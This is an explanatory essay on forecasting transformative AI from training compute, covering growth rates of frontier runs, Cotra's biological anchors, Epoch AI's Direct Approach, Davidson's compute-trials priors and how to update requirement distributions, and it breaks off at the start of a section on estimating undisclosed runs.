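# Forecasting with training compute: how much will be needed and how fast it will be reached

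## Training compute and the two questions a forecast has to answer

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, until the model does well on a large body of examples. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence use training compute as a measure of the field's progress. A forecaster picks a milestone, such as AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and estimates how much training compute it would take. The forecaster then estimates when a developer could carry out a training run of that size, which depends on how fast the largest training runs are growing.

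The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, whereas FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. People often confuse the two, so it is worth checking which one a source means.

Many public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Its *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counts only the final training run, because developers seldom publish how much compute they use on experiments and abandoned attempts. Researchers can estimate training compute by counting operations from the model's design and the length of training, or by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the speed at which they ran. The second method is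 rougher. In 2022, Epoch AI often had to assume that chips worked at 10% of their peak speed, and it sometimes guessed the type of chip from the year a paper was published.

For a sense of scale, take Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million hours of work by H100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), cost about $490 million and consumed 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. One H100 on its own would have needed some 28,000 years. A formula that Epoch AI uses ties operations, speed and money together:

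cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The Grok 4 figures imply that each chip averaged about 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s, a little over half of the 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s that Epoch AI enters as the peak. A price of about $2 per chip-hour is consistent with the cost figure. These inputs are uncertain because they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

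The frontier means the largest training runs at a given date, but sources define it differently. Some track only the record run. Epoch AI's database counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, while the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes the top five language models. A trend fitted to the top ten will be lower than one fitted to the record runs, so a forecast that takes its starting point from one definition and its growth rate from another is slightly inconsistent.

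### Why the scale is logarithmic

If training compute were plotted on a linear vertical axis with Grok 4 at a height of one metre, PaLM, a 2022 Google language model that took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train, would be five millimetres high. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the most influential forecast of this kind, estimates how much compute will be needed using several analogies between training a model and the making of a human brain. According to Epoch AI's explanation of the report, the central values for these analogies range from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP. On the same axis, the upper value would be at a height more than forty times the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

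A logarithmic axis fixes this by giving every factor of ten the same length. Forecasters call a factor of ten an order of magnitude, or OOM. On this axis, PaLM is at 24.4, Grok 4 at 26.7 and Cotra's highest value at 41, so all three fit on a page.

The logarithm also suits training compute because compute grows by multiplication. If the frontier grows fivefold each year, the amount added each year also grows fivefold, and the curve on an ordinary axis soon becomes nearly vertical. On a logarithmic axis, the same growth adds an equal step every year and makes a straight line. A change in the growth rate that would be hard to see on an ordinary axis appears as a bend in that line. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the full paper behind Epoch AI's summary, fitted such lines to record-setting models and found a slope of 0.2 OOM a year for 1952 to 2009, and 0.5 OOM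 a year for 2016 to 2022 with two versions of the Go-playing program AlphaGo left out.

Published growth rates for training compute are given as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor r each year, it grows by log10(r) OOM per year and doubles every 12 × log10(2) ÷ log10(r) months, or about 3.61 divided by the OOM per year. Epoch AI gives the current growth rate as 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times on its overview page. That is 0.70 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

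| Growth per year | Pace (OOM per year) | Doubling time | Time for a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 20 months |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 6× | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Doubling times are the form most likely to mislead, because a smaller number means faster growth and equal differences between doubling times do not mean equal differences in pace. OOM per year has the advantage that the growth rates of factors that multiply can be added. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5 times a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49 times a year. These rates are 0.54 and 0.17 OOM per year, and their sum is close to the 0.70 OOM per year at which training compute has grown. The comparison is loose because the chip figure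 starts only in 2023, but it shows how a forecaster can estimate the growth of compute by adding the growth rates of its components.

### Where the frontier is, how fast it moves and what the milestone needs

Write x(t) for the base-10 logarithm of the frontier's training compute t years from now. If growth holds steady, then

x(t) = x0 + g·t

where x0 is the frontier's present position and g is the pace in OOM per year. Write X for the logarithm of the compute requirement, the training compute at which the milestone would be reached. The milestone arrives when x(t) passes X, and the wait until then is

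T = (X − x0) ÷ g

Take x0 = 26.7, which is Grok 4, and suppose that X is 30.2. The gap is 3.5 OOM, a factor of about 3,200. At 0.7 OOM a year the frontier crosses it in five years. (The value of X here is only for the arithmetic.)

A forecaster knows none of the three inputs exactly, and errors in some affect the forecast more than errors in others. x0 is becoming less certain every year because companies have stopped publishing the numbers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence up to August 2026 and found no training compute estimate for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The largest known run may therefore be well short of the largest actual run. Still, an error in x0 changes the forecast fairly little. If the true frontier is twice as large as the known one, the wait shrinks by one doubling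 time, about five months; if it is ten times as large, by 1.4 years.

An error of one OOM in X likewise shifts the forecast by 1.4 years at this pace, but the values Cotra considered for X span thirteen OOMs.

An error in g works differently, because its effect on the forecast date grows with the distance still to cover. If the gap is 3.5 OOM, the wait is 5.8 years at a growth rate of 4 times a year and 4.5 years at 6 times a year, a difference of little more than a year. If the gap is 10 OOM, the same two rates give 16.6 and 12.9 years, a difference of almost four years. The growth rate therefore matters more to someone who thinks the milestone is far off, and that person also has to assume that a rate fitted to the last few years will hold for much longer.

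All of this assumes fixed algorithms, but algorithms improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. If today's algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. A requirement must therefore state its base year ("10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms"), and subtracting today's raw x0 from an X in 2020 terms overstates the gap.

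### Why forecasters keep the questions apart

Cotra split her forecast into two questions: how much compute a milestone needs, and when a developer could afford that much. Epoch AI later built a similar model with four adjustable parts: investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement. The first three determine how fast developers approach the milestone, and the last determines how far they have to go.

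The forecast is split mainly because its two halves rest on different kinds of evidence. The pace can be estimated from records of the dates and sizes of training runs, chip prices, and company spending. A forecaster can fit a line to these records, argue about whether the trend will continue, and check the prediction within a year or two. Nobody has trained a system that meets the compute requirement for the milestone, so there is no record of what that requirement is. Cotra had to estimate it by analogy with the brain, while Epoch AI's model uses scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's training compute and its error. Epoch AI calls the requirement the "significantly trickier" of Cotra's two questions, which if anything understates the difficulty. Giving only a single date would hide that the pace is estimated from measurements and the requirement mostly from argument.

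Separating the two questions also helps people see what they disagree about, which comparing dates alone might not. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes a model whose milestone is AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In the comments on the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo invited readers to load Davidson's best-guess scenario and change the requirement to 3×10^29, with two further changes marked optional. The two differ by 6.5 OOM on X, though both are willing to use the same model for everything else. At 0.7 OOM a year, that difference amounts to about nine years, before any allowance for better algorithms. Kokotajlo had earlier changed the settings in the spreadsheet version of Cotra's model one after another to see which of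 his differences with her moved the date most. The largest effect again came from their different probabilities for the training requirement.

New evidence can also change the estimate of one quantity without affecting the others. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported, from about 15 models, that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI later gathered data on more than 120 models and found a doubling time closer to 6 months. That lowers the pace from 1.06 OOM a year to 0.60 and lengthens the time needed to close a gap of 3.5 OOM from 3.3 years to 5.8. The new data gave no reason to change estimates of X. Conversely, Cotra's largest source of uncertainty is how much data a model must process before it becomes clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. An experiment that settled this would change the estimate of X by several OOM without affecting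 the growth of training runs.

The separation is imperfect. If a company disclosed tomorrow that it had finished a run of 10^28 FLOP, x0 would jump, and so would the fitted g, because the new point would steepen the fitted line. Two quantities can also be statistically dependent even when they are estimated separately.

### The assumption under the method

The method assumes that more training compute brings the milestone nearer. If it doesn't, X is not a meaningful threshold, and the compute used in frontier training runs could grow indefinitely without the milestone being reached.

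There are decent reasons to believe that more compute leads to better AI. Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Scaling laws also support this view. Epoch AI even describes scale as the dominant factor in AI progress, with more compute, power and data consistently producing better performance.

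The assumption is disputed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers revised, calls this arguably the central disagreement in the field. Supporters see no principled reason for scaling laws to fail at any particular size, and they regard the breadth of what current systems can do as a sign that the systems are learning something general. Critics such as Yann LeCun hold that current language models lack a working model of the world and will not acquire one by growing. Some of these critics also doubt that such systems could invent the architectures that would succeed where they fail. Data may also run short. One estimate in the report is that language models will exhaust the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether synthetic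 data can fully replace it.

Consistent gains so far are evidence that more compute improves performance on the things people measure, but concluding that it will reach the milestone requires a further inference. Sarma and colleagues write of the brain analogies that the link from an amount of compute to general intelligence is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

The framework can represent part of this doubt. In Davidson's account of Cotra's approach, a forecaster may assign some probability to no amount of compute being enough with present ideas, which amounts to an infinite X. Unless new ideas change the requirement, this limits how probable the milestone can be, however fast the frontier moves. Someone who agrees with LeCun can use the same equation and assign most of the probability to an infinite X.

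A milder doubt is whether someone will build the system once the frontier passes X. Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to obtain the necessary computation, which is a narrower question than when someone will build the system. A developer might have the compute but lack the data or run into regulation, and a different approach might need less compute. Cotra thought her model gave too much probability to early dates, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and too little to reaching the milestone over the long run, because researchers would probably find routes other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

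## How much compute a milestone may need

A requirement distribution is a probability distribution over X, the base-10 logarithm of the compute requirement. Forecasters usually draw it as a curve of probability per OOM, so the area under the curve from 30 to 31 is the probability that the milestone needs between 10^30 and 10^31 FLOP. The same distribution can be written in cumulative form as F(x), the probability that a run of 10^x FLOP would be enough. F rises with x, and it rises fastest where the probability per OOM is highest.

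F need not reach 100%. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability that no amount of compute would be enough (an infinite X), F levels off at 90%. Plotting software tends to rescale every curve to a total of 100%, which can hide the missing 10%. To avoid this, Cotra represented the missing share with a dummy hump at the far right of her chart, whose position had no meaning.

The cumulative curve, F, also gives the chance that the next OOM of compute will be enough if 10^x FLOP has already failed. That chance is (F(x+1) − F(x)) ÷ (1 − F(x)). If F is 30% at 10^30 FLOP and 40% at 10^31, it is 10 ÷ 70, or about 14%.

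The simplest distribution is log-uniform, which gives every OOM in a range the same probability. If the range is 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, each OOM gets 10%. This suits someone who can name the lowest and highest plausible values but has no opinion about which values in between are more likely. It is odd at the edges, though, where the probability drops abruptly from 10% per OOM to zero.

A distribution that is uniform in plain FLOP over the same range instead puts 90% of the probability in the top OOM, because the stretch from 10^36 to 10^37 FLOP makes up about 90% of the range. The OOM below it gets 9%, and the bottom eight share the last 1%. Someone who meant to express ignorance has therefore claimed 99% confidence that the requirement exceeds 10^35 FLOP. That claim depends almost entirely on the upper limit they happened to choose. Raising the limit to 10^38 FLOP would put about 90% of the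 probability above 10^37 FLOP.

A lognormal distribution is a normal bell curve over X. With a centre of 32 and a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the most probable OOM has about 13% of the probability, the range from 10^29 to 10^35 has 68%, and the tails never reach zero. A mixture is a weighted sum of several distributions, F(x) = w1·F1(x) + w2·F2(x) + …, with one term for each hypothesis about what determines the requirement, so it can have several peaks. If the weights add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the probability that no amount of compute would be enough.

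### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) combines six hypotheses about how much compute researchers would have needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020 and two to five years to work on the design. A transformative model is a single AI model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

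Three of the six anchors share a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the model's computation per subjective second, not the cumulative probability above. Epoch AI describes a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. Cotra centres F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters. She estimates it at about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K·P^α is the number of training examples. The exponent α is about 0.8, taken from scaling laws, so the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

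The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. Predicting the next word gives immediate feedback, but learning a new profession over several months doesn't. Evolution may have shaped the ability to learn a profession through feedback that came once a generation. Cotra considers any value of H from one second to decades plausible.

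Real training would mix horizons, but the effective horizon would still depend heavily on the mix. In one of her toy models, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest-horizon skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 subjective years if q is 0.2. Nobody has measured q, and because H multiplies the whole formula, going from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the requirement by about five OOM.

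She therefore treats short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors, and adds three that rest on other biological quantities.

| Anchor | What it rests on | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32, plus 3 OOM | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula above, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, one parameter per byte of the genome, H from 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
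| Medium horizon | Formula above, H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Formula above, H from 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. Cotra adds three orders of magnitude, partly because machines learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She then raises the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP to account for what companies had already tried. For the evolution anchor, she assumes 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with a nematode worm's nervous system running at 10^4 FLOP/s, over 10^16 seconds,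 which gives 10^41 FLOP. She suspects that researchers could do better than natural selection, which worked with needlessly large populations and noisy signals of fitness, but she leaves the estimate unchanged as what she calls an easy fudge to make up for computation she might have missed.

Cotra based her weights largely on cumulative judgements rather than scoring each anchor separately. She put the chance that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would be enough at 90%; she could understand someone saying 75%, but not 50%. One of her reasons is AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which on her accounting is less than one second of evolution, and a second of evolution produced nothing comparable. She then gave 80% to the long-horizon anchor's compute or less, because she regards that anchor as a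 naive default that errs on the cautious side. The four anchors that need the least compute received 65% between them, which left 15% for the long-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor.

Some of this can be tested in principle. If the genome were the right guide to the number of parameters, the same should hold for a mouse, whose genome is about the same size as a human's. Cotra calculated that training a mouse-like model to pick up new games would then have cost around $2.25 million. Nobody had managed it by 2020, despite various attempts, so she gave the genome anchor less weight. Most of the weights have no such check, and she says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

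The resulting mixture is very wide, as it should be given its inputs. It extends from just above 10^23 FLOP to well past 10^41, because half of the evolution anchor's probability lies above its median. Placing each anchor's whole weight at its median gives a rough cumulative probability of 25% at 10^31 FLOP, 65% at 3×10^34 and 90% at 10^41.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, a method that doesn't use the brain as a reference point. It begins with a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether an expert or an AI model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still can't tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model can presumably write scientific papers, which Epoch AI considers a strong candidate for a transformative ability.

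Scaling laws connect this test to compute. Epoch AI uses one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable error, L − E, measures how far the model's text departs from real text. It is also the average amount of evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token, in units of natural logarithms. Human judges are slower than ideal ones, so Epoch AI multiplies by a slowdown factor s:

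text length needed = s × ln(odds) ÷ (L − E)

Suppose the judge wants odds of 10 to 1, a figure chosen for this example, and take Epoch AI's central values for the rest. The middle of Epoch AI's range for the text length is about 21,000 tokens and the median slowdown factor is 53, so an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. The avoidable error must then be no more than 2.3 ÷ 400, or about 0.006 per token. With Epoch AI's parameters (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the model that needs the least compute to reach that error has about 8×10^14 parameters and trains on about 2×10^18 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10^34 FLOP.

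The answer depends strongly on the inputs with the least evidence behind them. In this formula, a text ten times as long requires 1/0.34 + 1/0.28 = 6.5 OOM more compute. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the text length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone spreads the requirement over 13 OOM. The slowdown factor has the same effect on the result, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter, since there are no reliable data on how quickly trained judges tell the two kinds of text apart. Epoch AI got both ranges by polling its own staff. The method is direct in that it uses measured scaling laws, but most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from guesses about judges. It also extends a law fitted to internet text nine OOM beyond the largest run of early 2023 and applies it to scientific writing.

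Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound. A model that imitates experts this well should be enough, but someone may find a cheaper way to automate good reasoning than imitating it word by word. To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI shrinks every distance from 10^25 FLOP to five-sevenths of its size:

X_new = 25 + (5/7) × (X_old − 25)

The correction lowers a bound of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30 and one of 10^39 to 10^35, so higher bounds fall further. The example above drops from 10^34 to about 10^31.4. The fraction of five-sevenths looks like a judgement about how loose the bound is, and a different fraction would be about as easy to defend.

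Barnett also moved the Direct Approach's distribution down by a few orders of magnitude, because it was an upper bound, to get his personal distribution. He centred it on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If it is lognormal, he gives about a 16% chance that the requirement is below 10^29 FLOP and the same chance that it is above 10^35 FLOP.

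One critic thought the Direct Approach's curve was far too high, because imitating humans is an inefficient route to powerful AI. The critic favoured something like 4 OOM more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about 10^25 FLOP. Barnett's central estimate is 7 OOM more than GPT-4. He replied that he was counting effective compute, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was plausibly about 3 OOM by that measure, which put his estimate 2.3 such steps beyond GPT-4. The critic had reached 4 OOM by counting two steps of 2 OOM each, so the two estimates were closer than they had seemed.

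### Compute trials

Past failures to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) can also be the basis for a forecast, one that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain or on scaling laws. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956. This person knows only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive soon.

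Davidson divides the effort into trials, each of which might have succeeded. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% rise in total researcher-years, or a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. An increase of one order of magnitude (OOM) in that compute contains ln(10) ÷ ln(1.01), or about 231, trials. He uses percentages because he is unsure of the order of magnitude needed, and a given percentage rise counts the same at any scale.

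The rule for learning from failure generalises one that Laplace devised for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If p is the probability of success on the first trial and n trials have failed, the probability for the next trial is

v ÷ (v/p + n)

where v, the number of virtual successes, controls how stubbornly the forecaster holds to p. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with p = 1/100. After 100 failures the probability falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Laplace's own rule is the case v = 1 and p = 1/2, which would have had the founders of the field expecting AGI in the first year with a probability of 50%. Davidson prefers v = 1 with a far smaller p.

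With v = 1 the algebra simplifies, and compute trials turn into an ordinary requirement distribution. Define M = (1/p − 1 + n) ÷ 231, which is the forecaster's initial pessimism and the failures so far, both expressed in OOM. The probability that k more OOM will be enough is then

k ÷ (M + k)

If M is 10, the chance of reaching the milestone is 9% within the next OOM and 33% within the next five, and the median is ten OOM away. Even after a hundred more OOM, there is still a 9% chance that the milestone has not been reached.

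The forecast depends heavily on M, and there is little evidence for choosing its value. Davidson chooses p by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took, and he finds that p affects the result more than any other input. He also has to decide when failures began to count. For compute trials, he gives half the weight to 1956 and half to the date when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable. The later date excludes most of the failures and makes M much smaller. His central estimate also starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible. The method takes into account only whether an AI system is AGI, so the forecast would be the same whether the latest model could barely write a sentence or could do a week's work for a programmer.

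### When the frontier passes part of the range

Suppose a forecaster's distribution is log-uniform from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, with 10% set aside for "no amount would be enough". Each of the ten orders of magnitude gets 9%. The largest training runs then reach 10^30 FLOP, and the milestone has not arrived. The simplest update is to remove the 27% assigned to the range below 10^30 FLOP and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.73 so that they add up to 100%.

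Each surviving OOM rises from 9% to 12.3%, and the share for "no amount" rises from 10% to 13.7%. The median moves from about 10^32.6 to 10^34.1. So failure makes the milestone look further away on the scale and also more likely within the next OOM, which sounds contradictory but isn't. The frontier has moved 3 OOM, while the median has moved only half as far. (The frontier here means effective compute, with the same base year as the distribution.)

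Ruling out compute levels already reached without the milestone hardly changes a lognormal with a thin lower tail at first. With Barnett's centre and spread, only 4% of the probability lies below 10^26.7 FLOP, the size of the largest known training run, and removing it raises the median by 0.15 orders of magnitude. If the largest run reached 10^30 FLOP without the milestone, 25% of the original probability would be removed and the median would rise to 10^33 FLOP.

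Under the log-uniform distribution, leaving aside the share for "no amount", three OOM of failure raise the chance that the next OOM is enough from 1 in 10 to 1 in 7. With compute trials and M = 10, the same failures lower it from 1 in 11 to 1 in 14. A forecaster who believes in an upper limit concludes from failure that the milestone is getting close, whereas Davidson's isolated observer concludes that it is harder than it looked. Both follow Bayes' rule, and we can't tell from the data which of them started with the better prior.

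A sharp cut also leaves out the chance that a developer with enough compute still misses the milestone. Cotra's cut in 2020 was more gradual. She removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, and kept all of it above 10^27. Between the two, the share she kept rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. She reasoned that AlphaStar had cost about $1 million and companies could afford far more, so if a slightly larger run would have produced a transformative model, somebody would probably have paid for it.

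This cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's. In a mixture, an anchor that loses probability this way should also lose weight, because a hypothesis that predicted success where there was failure has become less credible. The lifetime anchor's 30% loss means multiplying its weight by 0.7 before rescaling. Cotra lowered that weight, but she describes the update as almost a factor of two, which is rather more than her cut justifies.

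Epoch AI used a softer method for the Direct Approach. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment at some average rate. The rate grows with the size C of the largest run, as (C/R)^0.3 per year, where R is the requirement. At C = R one expects about one arrival a year; at a hundredth of R, about one every four years. Epoch AI then updates on eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, all without success. The probability of that record, for a given R, is

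exp(−[8·(10^17/R)^0.3 + 2·(10^23/R)^0.3 + (10^25/R)^0.3])

and each value of R keeps that fraction of its prior probability before rescaling.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Kept after a sharp cut at 10^25 | Kept under Cotra's 2020 cut | Kept under the Poisson update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| 10^26 | 100% | 75% | 46% |
| 10^28 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 10^30 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The Poisson update cuts the probability of a 10^26 requirement by more than half, although nobody had trained a run of that size, because under this model a run of 10^25 would already have had a fair chance of succeeding. The requirement is now the scale at which success becomes likely within a year, rather than a threshold below which it is impossible. This seems closer to how technologies arrive, but how gradually the chance of success rises with compute depends on the exponent, which Epoch AI simply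 fixed at 0.3.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In 2021, Kokotajlo considered the high end of the distribution by asking what researchers could do with the ideas of 2020 and roughly 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times as much compute as the largest training runs at the time. He sketched several projects that would use that much compute, including one that would evolve intelligence inside a simulation, and concluded that 12 extra OOM would probably be enough.

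Suppose a reader agrees with Kokotajlo and gives 80% to "12 OOM or fewer". The reasons for thinking that 12 would be enough are almost as good for 11, and nearly that good for 10, so the cumulative probability shouldn't drop sharply just below 12. Someone who puts more than 60% between 7 and 12 OOM also claims to know the requirement fairly precisely, on a question where nobody knows much. Kokotajlo suggested that a reader who gives 80% to 12 OOM or fewer should give at least 50% to 9 or fewer and perhaps 25% to 6 or fewer. His argument thus shifts a good deal of probability to smaller requirements, which the frontier will reach soon.

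Those numbers are less extreme than they may seem. They average about 4% per OOM for the first six OOMs, 8% for the next three and 10% for the last three, so the probability per OOM may still rise towards the far end. Spreading the 80% evenly would give nearly 7% per OOM and 40% by the sixth.

One critic replied that a plan to build something for 10^12 dollars gives no reason to believe it can be built for 10^6. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to a bridge being built near your home town, which you think might need anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons of steel. If you then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, you would spread the probability you had placed above that figure over all the lower values, not just those slightly below it. Even 10^3 tons would become more likely than before.

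Another critic pointed out that this works only if the evidence bears equally on everything that is left. Toss two fair coins. You score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Now you see that the second coin is heads. That rules out a score of 3, and cutting and rescaling would give 67% and 33%. The right answer is 50% each. The second coin has no bearing on the first, so all of the excluded probability goes to a score of 2. The general rule is

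new probability of k ∝ old probability of k × probability of the evidence if k is true

and plain rescaling is the special case in which the last factor is the same for every surviving k.

The difference can be large. Suppose you give 20% to 6 OOM or fewer, 50% to between 6 and 12, and 30% to more than 12, and Kokotajlo then persuades you to rule out more than 12. Rescaling the other two probabilities raises the first from 20% to 29%. But perhaps your 20% depended entirely on a surprising synergy between methods, while his scenarios use only existing methods at an enormous scale. Then the 20% should stay the same, and the whole 30% should move to the middle range.

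Kokotajlo didn't see why his scenarios should count against the near end, since they made no claim about it. The critic agreed that the near end should gain something and thought the right answer lay somewhere between full rescaling and no change, but didn't know where. The critic is right about the mathematics, because redistributing excluded probability requires saying why it was there and what the remaining probability depends on. Kokotajlo's complaint about overconfident spikes is stronger, and it doesn't need rescaling.

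The frontier has since covered about 3.7 of the 12 OOM, from GPT-3 at about 10^23 FLOP to the largest known run, without reaching the milestone. Someone who had spread 80% of their probability evenly over the 12 OOM would have ruled out about a quarter of their total probability. Each remaining OOM would now hold about 9% instead of 7%, and the share beyond 12 OOM would have grown from 20% to 27%. These figures make no allowance for better algorithms.

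### Whether brains are evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects biological anchors altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, he doesn't trust the anchors as guides to what a machine would need. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as engineers could build an aeroplane in 1920 when nobody could in 1900. If that happens, a requirement that assumes 2020 methods would be based on methods that nobody uses. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better and find it.

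Cotra's report partly answers this by interpreting the anchors broadly. Any successful training run whose compute falls within an anchor's range counts as that anchor being right, whatever method the researchers used. The anchors are then labels for ranges of compute, and biology only helps decide how much weight each range gets. This makes the anchors harder to refute but less informative.

Alexander offers two replies. As of 2026 no shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred, and models had kept improving mostly predictably as compute grew. This counts against the prediction of a new paradigm, but it is poor evidence for the anchors, because progress would look equally steady with a threshold of 10^28 FLOP or 10^38.

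His other reply is that the strange anchors hardly matter. The highest and lowest cancel out, and a model with only the central one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same estimate. That may be true of the median, but it can't be true of the tails, which matter to anyone worried about early arrival. Half of the short-horizon anchor's 20% weight and more than half of the lifetime anchor's 5% lie below 10^31 FLOP, so dropping those two anchors removes at least 12 percentage points from the early end.

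Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out. His evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task an AI system can complete. He argues that systems already do tasks that take people seconds or hours, yet transformative AI has not followed. But Cotra's horizon is the time before feedback arrives during training, whereas METR measures what the finished system can do. Cotra noted that the effective horizon might turn out short because skills learned over short horizons could carry over to long ones. Models that learn mostly by predicting the next token and then work for hours on a task therefore seem to support the short-horizon anchor more than they refute it.

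Another defence separates the framework from the anchors. In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post with which Cotra released her draft, a reader who wanted her distribution moved substantially to the left still called her report the best thing ever written on the subject. The commenter argued that the framework assumes very little. Someone who believes that data is the real bottleneck can put a lot of probability far to the right and let it drift left as data collection improves. Likewise, Yudkowsky's disbelief in the anchors would be a reason to draw a different curve. This seems right, but accepting it means accepting his main point, since the framework without the anchors doesn't determine where the curve should be.

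The Direct Approach, which doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain, gives about 10^34 FLOP in the worked example, close to the 3×10^34 of the anchor Cotra weights most heavily. This agreement is only weak evidence for either figure. The Direct Approach's figure assumes 2023 algorithms, while Cotra's assumes 2020 algorithms. Halving the assumed text length would also have lowered the Direct Approach's answer by two OOM, and the people whose guesses set that length knew Cotra's report well.

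## Where frontier training compute stands and how fast it has grown

How long it will take to reach a given compute requirement depends on how large the largest training runs are now and how fast they are growing. Outsiders have to estimate both, because the leading developers rarely say how much compute they use.

### Estimating an undisclosed run

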